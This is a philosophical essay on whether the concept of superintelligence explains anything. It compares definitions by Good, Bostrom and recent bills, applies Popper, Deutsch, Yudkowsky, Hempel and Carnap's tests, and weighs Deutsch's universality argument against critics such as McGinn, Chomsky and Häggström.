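# Whether the Concept of Superintelligence Explains Anything

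## What superintelligence means, and how to tell whether an idea explains anything

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of humans in nearly every kind of mental work, not just in a single specialty such as chess. Writers usually mean a machine, though some definitions also include an altered brain or a well-organised group of minds. The idea entered the technical literature in the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it widely known with a book in 2014. Since 2025, legislators in the United States and Britain have used the word in draft laws.

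People who agree about what present machines can do still disagree about whether the word is any use. Researchers who study the risks of AI mostly hold that it names a real property, and that anyone who knows a system has a great deal of it can predict something about what will happen if its goals and people's goals conflict. The physicist David Deutsch and the writers who follow him think the word has two possible meanings and is useless under both. A mind that works as human minds do, with a faster processor and more memory, is a person with better tools. A mind whose thoughts people could never follow, given any amount of time and help, is in Deutsch's view a supernatural being under a modern name. (His argument turns on the claim that people are universal in the way computers are, so that nothing understandable lies beyond them.)

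Advocates of a ban sometimes describe superintelligence in ways that could lead critics to call the idea supernatural. A scientist who signed a 2025 petition against superintelligence wrote in Asia Times that AI companies want "not merely smarter tools". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one supporter, the actor Stephen Fry, as saying that superintelligence would by definition produce "a power that we could neither understand nor control". But none of the usual definitions requires superintelligence to be impossible to understand.

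### The definitions

Later writers started from a definition by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good described a machine "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This inference depends heavily on the word "all". It also depends on what "any man" means, which Good left vague. No one person designs a computer, so a machine could surpass every individual engineer and still design worse computers than the company that employs them.

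In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ...". A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it only plays chess. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He also left open whose interests determine which domains count, how much is "greatly", and whether "humans" means typical people or the best in each field. In a 1998 essay, he had used a stricter comparison, with "the best human brains", and had excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not count them as intellects.

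By 2014 Bostrom had come to include groups in the concept, and he distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better.

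Bostrom had no example of quality superintelligence, so he argued by analogy. Other animals lack complex structured language, and making chimpanzees faster or more numerous presumably wouldn't give it to them. People may lack some talents in the same way. Deutsch's objection applies only to this form of superintelligence, since he regards speed and numbers as ordinary equipment. Two people can therefore both cite Bostrom correctly while one means a very fast office and the other means something as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Bostrom thought the difference might matter less than it seems, because each form could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

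Campaigners and legislators have since needed their own definitions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 petition for a prohibition that Fry and others signed, has more than 71,000 signatures. A few weeks before its launch, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) had proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which defines superintelligence. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, summarised in their one-page *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

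| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Range | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any human, however clever | "far surpass" | all intellectual activities | none |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all domains of interest | none |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | all humans | "significantly outperform" | essentially all cognitive tasks | none |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | humans | "match or exceed" | most domains or tasks | long autonomous operation, and possible self-modification that could escape human control |
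| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | humans | "match or exceed" | a broad range of domains or tasks | none, and the ability to disempower humanity also suffices by itself |
| ControlAI, 2026 | nobody | none | none | power to damage UK security seriously by defeating or evading the state's authorities |

The Sanders–Casar bill sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than Good did, because it includes machines that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Such a machine is closer to what researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system about as capable as a human at most cognitive work. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, dropped the word "match" and reported the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which restored the usual meaning without comment. The petition's wording also varies, since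 its text refers to "essentially all" tasks, while Hardin wrote "most" in the press release. President Trump has announced that he will call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Such differences can change whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against the main families of AGI definition. The claim was that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a system's profile of abilities or on how efficiently it picks up new skills. The economic definitions could not settle it without data on replaced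 workers. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Every comparative definition in the table leaves the same choices unspecified.

### Coherence, explanation and forecast

In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government about superintelligence. The minister answered that people are still debating both its definition and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Whether a concept makes sense, whether anyone will build the thing it describes, and whether it explains anything are three separate questions.

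Whether an idea is coherent, whether the thing it describes can exist, and whether it explains anything are separate questions. The idea of a largest prime number is incoherent, as Euclid in effect proved. A frictionless plane is coherent, and although no engineer will ever make one, physics teachers use it to explain how real objects slide. Blockbuster films are coherent as an idea and they exist, but saying that people went to see a film because it was a blockbuster doesn't explain why they went.

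Deutsch argues that no mind could be beyond human understanding, and that calling a faster mind "superintelligent" adds nothing to calling it "faster". He could be right about both even if a company built a machine that outperformed everyone at everything. Rapid progress in AI doesn't refute him by itself, because it bears on what people will build and only indirectly on what the word "superintelligence" explains.

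### Four tests

Philosophers of science have long tried to distinguish explanations from statements that only sound like explanations. Four of their tests suit the concept of superintelligence.

Karl Popper asked which possible observations a theory rules out. His favourite example of a theory that failed this test was Alfred Adler's psychology of inferiority feelings. Popper complained that an Adlerian could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. The Adlerian would say that the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared commit a crime, and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend near the Sun by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have found that it did not.

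A concept is neither true nor false and rules nothing out, so Popper's test applies to the sentences in which people use it. "There will be a superintelligence one day" fails the test because the absence of a superintelligence on any given date would not refute it. "No human team will beat this system at any of these twenty tasks" passes because a single human win would refute it. "A superintelligence could defeat the British state" is a risky claim under Bostrom's definition. Under ControlAI's, it is almost true whatever happens, because the drafters put the conclusion into the definition. That is reasonable in a criminal statute, which is meant to catch dangerous systems and not to test a theory, but it means that nobody should cite the statutory definition as evidence of danger.

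Deutsch thinks Popper's test accepts too many bad explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he requires an explanation to be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. His example is the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, whose mother Demeter governs the harvest. The gods agree that Persephone must return to Hades for part of every year, and while she is gone Demeter grieves and the world turns cold. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and observing the seasons in Australia would have refuted it. But a believer could then have supposed that Demeter chills only the lands near her. Deutsch also offers a rival version, in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his realm, and the heat she drives out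 warms the surface. It fits the Greek seasons equally well. In the modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis makes sunlight strike each hemisphere more directly for half the year. Nobody can change the tilt in this explanation without also changing what it implies about the length of the days and the timing of the southern winter.

In essays from 2007 onward, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work full time on the risks of superintelligence, instead asks that beliefs "pay rent" in predictions, and he uses simplicity to choose between theories that predict equally well. He would also reject the Persephone myth, but because it is too complex. He argued that "Thor is angry" seems a simpler account of lightning than the equations of electromagnetism only because the English sentence is short. A computer program that produced the right lightning from Thor's moods would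 have to include a working model of Thor's mind, and would be far longer than one containing the equations. The same goes for Demeter and the weather. On this view, "hard to vary" may be little more than another name for simplicity, since the theory could do without any detail that a storyteller can change at will.

An idea can meet Yudkowsky's standard and still fail the other, though. The ideal form of his standard is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that no real computer could carry out. It considers every possible program, discards those that contradict the data so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. A remaining program predicts well but need not explain anything. It might just simulate the world, and a person could read through it without understanding the world any better. Deutsch had made much the same point in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) with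 an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment. Engineers who submit a spaceship design learn that the ship will explode on take-off, but not why or what to change.

Yudkowsky can fairly object that Deutsch's criterion offers no obvious reason to trust an explanation tested in advance over an equally hard-to-vary one written afterwards to fit the same results. People easily come to see past events as obvious, and recording a prediction beforehand is the best protection against that. Much of the disagreement over superintelligence follows from this difference in standards, since Yudkowsky is fairly content with a concept that lets him predict who will win, while Deutsch wants an explanation of how they will win.

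Asking for a mechanism means asking how something happens. A bird guidebook, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, can describe a species accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation shaped the modern debate, held that people explain an event when they show, from laws and circumstances, that it was to be expected. If penicillin makes recovery from a streptococcus infection highly probable, and Jones took penicillin and recovered, those facts explain Jones's recovery by Hempel's standard. A stricter standard also requires the mechanism, which is that penicillin blocks the enzymes bacteria use to build their cell walls. From that fact a doctor can work out things the recovery rate doesn't show, such as that the drug won't work against a virus, which has no cell wall. A reliable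 link between intelligence and success would likewise meet Hempel's standard, but meeting the stricter one would require describing how the system searches, what it stores, and how it learns.

Rudolf Carnap's test is the most lenient, and perhaps the slowest to give a result. Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept by an exact one "explication". He thought we can ask only whether an explication is satisfactory, not whether it is correct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) lists Carnap's four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful concept, in Carnap's words, is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". When zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, their concept of fish became less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful.

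Temperature is a very successful explanatory concept. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then ranked them as warmer and colder, and finally assigned numbers with the thermometer. Thermometer readings sometimes differ from what people feel. On a winter morning, an iron railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Physicists accepted the discrepancy because temperature appeared in many physical laws. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel rises in proportion to its temperature. Temperature also turned out to be related to the motion of molecules.

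"Superintelligent" is for now an imprecise word, like "hot". Chen warns that a definition is probably imprecise if it relies heavily on words such as "broad" or "complex". That is a problem for definitions that refer to "a broad range of domains", and "virtually all" is not much better. Researchers have tried to make intelligence measurable, and the best-known attempt is the Legg–Hutter measure, a formula for an agent's average success over all computable environments. Whether any such measure is fruitful will depend on how many laws people eventually state with its help, which, as Chen concedes, nobody can guarantee in advance.

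### The dormitive virtue

Philosophers have long used a scene from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) as the model of an explanation that only renames what it was supposed to explain. In the finale, a board of doctors asks a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He replies in mock Latin that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the delighted doctors admit him to the profession.

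"It won because it was more intelligent" may be an answer of this sort. Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute all define superintelligence by what a machine achieves and leave out what goes on inside it. If the word means success, then explaining a success by superintelligence is circular.

The candidate's answer still contains some information. Patients of the period often took opium dissolved in alcohol, so either ingredient could have made them drowsy. Saying "there is a sleep-causing power in the opium" attributes the effect to the opium, which could have been wrong. It also implies that the next dose will work on a different patient and without the alcohol. And it gave chemists a substance to investigate. Early in the nineteenth century, Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium. Words like "soluble" and "fragile" are informative in the same way. Each names a disposition,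 a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, and people predicted that salt would dissolve and glass would break long before anyone knew the physics.

If intelligence is a disposition, how much it explains depends on where the evidence for it comes from. If the only sign of a machine's intelligence is that it won the game, then saying it won because it was more intelligent is as empty as saying, as in Molière's joke, that opium causes sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. The explanation would be better if engineers had tested the machine on mathematics, translation and planning, and someone had used those scores to predict that it would win a kind of negotiation it had never encountered. That prediction could have failed, so its success would be some evidence that all the scores have a common cause.

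Anyone who uses Bostrom's concept to predict what a machine will do in a new domain assumes a common cause of this kind. For people the assumption is fairly safe, since psychologists since Charles Spearman in 1904 have found that those who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. For machines it is riskier. Aguilera Briones describes the results of researchers who gave AI systems a battery of tests modelled on human intelligence tests in 2025. They found a "jagged" profile, strong in areas that depend on dense knowledge but very weak in storing long-term memories. A machine's high score in one field is therefore weaker evidence about its performance in the next than a person's would be. Until the profile evens out, "it was more intelligent" explains a machine's success less well than it explains a person's.

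## David Deutsch's argument that no mind can understand what humans cannot

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that intelligent life elsewhere may take forms that people cannot conceive. A chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and Rees thinks some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains in the same way. If he is right, there could be a mind that understands things no human can, just as humans understand things no chimpanzee can. Such a mind would be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, whatever its speed.

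Deutsch quotes Rees in the third chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* and answers that this "cannot be so". He asks what exactly the human brain is supposed to lack, and sees two possibilities:

1. The brain lacks only speed and memory. Then people can understand the difficult parts of reality with the help of computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. Deutsch quotes a remark of Einstein's: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."
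2. The brain lacks something that no extra speed or memory could supply. Then part of the world is inexplicable, and believing in such a part is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Anyone prepared to believe in a realm that only superhuman beings can explain might as well have kept Persephone.

This dilemma rests on two claims about people. One is that human brains are computationally universal, meaning they can run any program, given enough time and memory. The other is that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand. Deutsch's readers often conflate the two claims, which causes much of the dispute.

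### Running any program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine. It reads one symbol from a paper tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol, moves one square along and starts again. Turing showed that one such machine, called "universal", can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. An engineer who wants the universal machine to do something new only has to change the tape. Turing modelled his machines on a human clerk doing sums on squared paper, so a person can also carry out their steps. Anyone who can follow rules and has enough paper can therefore run any program, though very slowly.

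In 1985 Deutsch extended the idea from clerks to physics, arguing that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. A brain is a physical object, so such a computer could simulate anything a brain does. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, a populariser of Deutsch's ideas, Deutsch described the result as a proof that holds if quantum theory is true. He added that nobody can prove anything about AGI without first having a theory of what an AGI is.

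In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why machines could not be fundamentally more intelligent than people, and Deutsch divided his answer into hardware and software. On hardware, he imagined someone who lacks the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and nobody could tell the difference. The same would be true of any brain part that let aliens understand things people don't. The only remaining hardware differences would be speed and memory, and people can add to both.

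No brain has Turing's endless tape, however, and nobody lives forever. A person who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would get through about seven billion words. An explanation that nobody could shorten below ten billion words would be too long for any one reader. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He told Patel that there are route-planning problems which people could not solve in the age of the universe, and he told the writer Sam Harris much the same about memory. If an alien's idea took up a terabyte and a brain held only a hundred gigabytes, he said in an interview that Harris (2016) published as *Surviving the Cosmos*, people could enlarge their brains without breaking any law of physics. (How large such advantages could become, and whether people could match them in time, is the subject of the next section.)

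Length may also matter less than it seems, because people value explanations largely for being much shorter than the facts they cover. If some fact had no explanation shorter than itself, the alien would have no explanation of it either. Deutsch made a related point to Patel about undecidable questions in mathematics, which no proof or procedure can settle. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists would call it *f* and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they could still understand the world.

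A harder objection for Deutsch is that running a program doesn't require understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he answers written questions from people outside well enough to satisfy a native speaker. Searle concluded that a computer running such a program would not understand Chinese either. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, usually by saying that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, but hardly anyone thinks that the man himself understands Chinese. If the rulebook described an alien's mind instead, a patient person could, in principle, carry out every step of the alien's thinking with a pencil and still have no idea what the alien had thought.

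Deutsch's remarks about chimpanzees raise the same difficulty. He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, and that some sort of "nanosurgery" could put it there. (He thinks the operation would be very immoral because, as he told Patel, it would create a person inside deficient hardware.) If what a brain could do after such an operation counts as what it can do now, then chimpanzees can understand quantum theory, and Rees chose a bad example. If it doesn't, then what people could understand after someone rebuilt their brains to match an alien's doesn't count as what they can understand now. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a blog post critical of Deutsch, likewise objects that radical augmentation would produce a different kind of intelligence and so could not show what human intelligence can do.

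Computational universality does not distinguish people from chimpanzees or laptops. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet by Deutsch's own account no laptop has ever explained anything. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives people's power to explain from the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. This leaves out the step from running programs to explaining things. Deutsch's argument needs a second claim, about explanation, which he has to support separately.

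### Reaching any explanation

For the software half of his answer, Deutsch said in the 2024 interview that being universal means "We can get to any idea" and then criticise it. He contrasted this with biological evolution, which has to proceed by small changes, each of which leaves a living animal, so wings can evolve only from something like limbs. An aircraft designer driving to work can consider making wings out of paper, see what is wrong with the idea, and drop it before the next traffic light, without any intermediate design having to fly. Since people can guess anything and criticise whatever they guess, Deutsch sees no barrier to what they can understand.

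He also points to a historical pattern he calls the jump to universality. Roman scribes needed new symbols or conventions to write larger numbers. The Indian system of ten digits, in which a digit's value depends on its position, can express any whole number. Its users wanted easier arithmetic and got this unlimited range as a by-product. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump, from a set of useful tricks to the ability to explain anything, and that no further jump is possible.

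The example of numerals supports Deutsch's argument less well than he needs. Ten digits and the rule about position can represent every whole number, but mathematicians had to add symbols for fractions, negative numbers and the square root of minus one. The system was universal only for the numbers its inventors had in mind, though someone who knew only whole numbers might well have thought it could represent every number. Human thought may likewise be universal only for the kinds of explanation people have come across, and Deutsch has no independent list of all the kinds there are.

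In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls it a guess that every true artificial intelligence would be a person, a general-purpose explainer, and he allows that there might be intermediate levels of universality below that one. He also believes that one difference in kind has already occurred. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he describes what distinguishes human brains from all other physical systems as "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". A reader may fairly ask why there should be only one such difference.

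Biologists disagree about how people came to differ from apes. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* describes human intelligence as an upgrade of what other primates have, with more neurons in the cortex and thicker insulation around the nerves. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* says that a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp. But it calls a purely quantitative account incomplete and proposes that a specialised ability, such as language, allowed a leap. A leap fits Deutsch's argument better, since a language in which people can state any thought is a good candidate for a universal system. Even so, evidence that one leap happened can't show that another is impossible. If the difference was only a matter of more cortex, Deutsch would class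 it with speed and memory, but he would then have to explain how a cortex with four times the area of a chimpanzee's gave people the ability to explain everything, when chimpanzees can't explain anything.

Deutsch concludes from universality that there can be "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He expects machines to help people think faster and remember more, and to take over the drudgery. But he writes that artificial scientists and philosophers will never use "concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding". This claim is about the closest the theory comes to a prediction, and the proofs that machines now produce are relevant to it.

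### Differences between people

If people are universal explainers, why are so many of them unable to follow quantum theory? Patel asked whether the "village idiot" could have created the theory of quantum computing. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip.

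Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage severe enough to stop them from learning, but that nearly a quarter of a population cannot all have faulty hardware. He said the rest lack the right software, which includes language, habits of logical thought and the wish to go through with the learning. Brett Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing in his brain prevents it. When Deutsch's own relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak.

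Patel then cited identical twins adopted at birth by different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days, and that even skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere. He suggested that the real cause might be how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some respect nobody has identified, and that adults might treat twins alike because of something in their appearance.

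This is a poor answer by Deutsch's own standard. The unknown respect could be anything, and the ages could be any ages, so the explanation is about as easy to vary as the myth of Demeter's grief. Deutsch made a better point when he complained that "it's hardware" doesn't explain much either until someone says which hardware and how it works. But Patel had a correlation that a genetic theory would predict, and Deutsch had to invent a cause to explain it another way.

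Harris pressed the same point with a thought experiment in which a plague in 1850 killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and all the survivors' descendants stayed at 100. He thought it obvious that there would be no internet and perhaps no concept of computation, so humanity would in effect be shut off from both. Deutsch rejected the premise that IQ scores would stay at 100, because he thinks they depend on culture. He added that the nightmare had actually happened, since for almost all of human existence people had the capacity for science but did nothing with it because their culture was wrong.

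That reply makes the capacity very hard to test. If people can be universal explainers for a hundred thousand years without explaining much, then no failure to understand something can count against the theory, because the failure can always be blamed on culture, lack of interest, bad schooling or injury. This wouldn't trouble Deutsch. When Patel asked him what could falsify the claim that all interesting problems are soluble, he said that it was a philosophical theory no experiment could refute, and that he held it because every particular claim of insolubility is a bad explanation. So the theory fails Popper's test, and whether it passes Deutsch's depends on how freely its defenders may choose among those excuses.

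In his 2022 essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel also argued that the hypothesis fails because it "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In the interview, he gave the example of a cat that climbs on to a counter and jumps at a door handle without ever having seen anyone do it, which looked to him like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch attributed the behavior to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes, which evolved for dealing with branches and undergrowth and happens to work on doors. Patel instead attributes the differences in intelligence to hardware and scale, and the podcast episode *Computational and Explanatory Universality* credits him with admitting that this explanation also has problems.

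His evidence counts strongly against one version of the theory. According to another episode, *Universality and IQ*, Hall holds that explanatory universality makes everyone equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn. But universality doesn't require that. A cheap phone and a supercomputer can run the same programs, though the supercomputer is far more capable. People could likewise be born with large differences in how fast they learn and how much they can keep in mind, and still all be able to reach the same ideas with enough time and help. Twin studies and literacy surveys therefore can't show that some ideas are beyond all humans. They do show that an idea someone could reach in principle may take them more than a lifetime.

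### Forrester's attack on Bostrom

Alan Forrester, a blogger who follows Deutsch and Popper, thinks that quality superintelligence would undermine human understanding more than Deutsch says. In *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom*, he argues roughly that a mind that was better in kind could understand things that people can't understand by science and reason. Those things would interact, directly or indirectly, with everything people think they understand. People couldn't understand the interactions or their results, so they "couldn't really understand anything properly". On this argument, Bostrom's conclusion would discredit the science and critical discussion he uses to support it.

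The weak step in Deutsch's argument is the inference that if humans could not understand everything, they could not understand anything. Nineteenth-century chemists knew nothing of quantum mechanics, which governs every chemical reaction, but they still understood much about why substances combine in fixed proportions. Newton explained the orbits of the planets without knowing that mass curves space and time. Deutsch himself argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand things at one level while ignoring the level below. People can work out how long a kettle will take to boil without tracking the molecules. If they had to understand the deeper level to understand anything about the upper one, nobody alive today would understand anything, because physics does not yet have a final theory.

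Bostrom also does not contradict himself by reasoning about the limits of reason. Turing used ordinary mathematics to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and nobody concludes from this that mathematics is worthless. Bostrom claimed only that some minds might understand things that humans cannot. Forrester would have a case if Bostrom had claimed that reason fails everywhere, or on the questions his book discusses.

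Forrester's argument still contains a useful idea, which is that things people can't understand would leave traces among the things they can, and these traces would look like stubborn anomalies. Scientists have plenty of anomalies, but one that no human will ever explain looks the same as one that nobody has explained yet.

### Explicable to whom?

The most serious gap in Deutsch's dilemma is in the step from "people can't understand it" to "it is inexplicable". Even if every fact could be explained by some possible mind, it doesn't follow that one kind of mind, the human kind, could explain every fact, just as every lock in a city may have a key without there being one key that opens them all.

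Rees only needs to deny the second claim. In his picture, the aliens understand their part of reality by good reasoning, and nothing in that part breaks a law of nature. Chimpanzees can't understand refrigerators, but that doesn't make refrigerators supernatural. When Deutsch calls a limit on human understanding "just another claim that the world is not explicable", he assumes that whatever is explicable is explicable to people, which is what he set out to show.

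Deutsch's best defence is about how people would use the idea. If someone explains a strange event by saying that a higher mind caused it in a way no human could follow, the same explanation would fit any other event equally well, and nobody could learn anything from it. As a playful example of such reasoning, Deutsch told Patel that one could equally suppose somebody had replaced Patel a minute ago with a robot programmed to say exactly what he was about to say. Deutsch said that anyone who claims something is impossible needs an argument for why, with steps that others can examine.

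Deutsch is right that "it was beyond us" explains nothing, and anyone who uses the word superintelligence that way deserves the comparison with Persephone. But a bad explanation of an event can still involve a thing that exists. And at least two writers have tried to give the argument with steps that he demands.

### McGinn and Chomsky on the limits of the mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a person properties that a monkey cannot. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. They can look for it by introspection, which reveals their experiences but not the brain, or by examining the brain, which reveals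 cells and chemicals arranged in space but no experiences. Scientists can also infer things they don't observe, but McGinn thought that they introduce new concepts only to explain what they do observe. Since nothing observed in a brain requires consciousness to explain it, he thought that studying the brain would not lead them to the property either.

McGinn's position is awkward for Deutsch because it involves nothing supernatural. McGinn held that the link between brain and mind is an ordinary natural fact, no more miraculous than digestion, and that it only seems miraculous to humans. A differently built mind might understand it easily. He also gave an argument that critics can examine step by step, and the doubtful step is his claim about where scientists get their concepts. Physicists have come up with curved space-time and particles that behave like waves, and neither seems to be a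 modest extension of what anyone had observed. A later neuroscientist may likewise find a concept that McGinn couldn't imagine.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from biology. He distinguished problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. Children learn a language from rather little evidence, and Chomsky explains this by an inborn structure that allows only certain kinds of grammar. The same structure makes those grammars easy to learn and others very hard or impossible to learn in the normal way. He expects the ability to do science to work like this too. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the concept of a prime number. People are animals too, and Chomsky sees no reason why they should be free of such limits.

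Chomsky notes that Newton and his contemporaries found it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. Physicists never made the pull intelligible in the way they had hoped. In his account, they lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making their theories intelligible. Deutsch would see this as progress, while Chomsky sees a limit that people learned to live with, so they disagree partly over what counts as understanding.

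Deutsch's reply to the argument from inborn structure, as he told Patel, is that some of a person's software may be genetic, but "that doesn't mean it's immutable". His favourite example, which he gave to Harris, is parachuting. People have an inborn fear of heights, and some of them turn it into a pleasure because they know that the parachute will probably open. This is a good answer when people can recognise what they have to overcome, as a parachutist can feel her fear. It is weaker when someone lacks a concept, because no particular feeling alerts them to the lack and they have no idea where to start.

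For that reason, nobody could give an example of a thought that humans can't have, so the lack of one is weak evidence for Deutsch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this against McGinn and Chomsky, pointing out that monkeys are not baffled by electrons, because a monkey can't even understand the question. People do understand questions about consciousness, at least well enough to argue over them, and that is some reason to hope for an answer. But it gives no reason to hope for answers to questions that nobody has been able to ask. McGinn and Chomsky haven't shown that there is anything people can't understand, but they have described how there could be without magic, a possibility that Deutsch's dilemma was supposed to rule out.

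### Losing to Magnus Carlsen

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström disputed Deutsch's claim that humans and AIs will never be other than equal "in every important sense". Even if people can eventually understand everything, Häggström wrote, they have plenty of shortcomings now, and Deutsch's theory does not rule out robots capable of exterminating them, a difference in military power that he considers important. In a comment under the later blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) argued that if universality protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, since Häggström is a universal explainer too.

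An anonymous reader objected that Deutsch had never argued this, and was largely right. When Harris asked whether some deep principle of computation prevents people from building a disastrous machine, Deutsch said no. He thinks AIs will be dangerous in the way that people are. His argument is also narrower than it seems. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Clifford Siskin's account of one of Deutsch's talks, lists among its main points that AGIs are people and that an ordinary AI program is the opposite of an AGI. The theory therefore doesn't cover a system that isn't a person and explains nothing, however many games or battles it wins. But Häggström had quoted the sentence correctly, and it is false as a claim about every important sense, since a beginner who can understand the same ideas about chess as Carlsen will still lose to him.

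Deutsch's argument supports a limit in principle. If minds are programs and people are universal explainers, then no machine or alien can have an idea that people could never understand, given unlimited time, memory and help. That people are universal explainers is a conjecture, which nobody has refuted but which Deutsch has not shown to be true. Even if it is true, the argument does not limit how much sooner one mind may reach an idea than another, or what it may do in the meantime. Deutsch made much the same distinction to Harris. For him, the claim that people could in principle follow any other mind is about "what must be so", while whether they will manage to live safely alongside such minds depends on "what is available to us if we play our cards right".

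## Whether greater speed, memory and copying amount to superintelligence

Deutsch expects machines to think faster than people and to remember more. Bostrom would call a machine that did so by a wide enough margin a speed superintelligence. Bernard Jennings, who writes about how minds and other systems cope with constraints, thinks that name is a mistake. He argues that AI researchers who talk about superintelligence are describing faster processors, larger memories and machines that pool what they learn. He thinks these amount only to "super-equipped intelligence", the same kind of thinking with better equipment.

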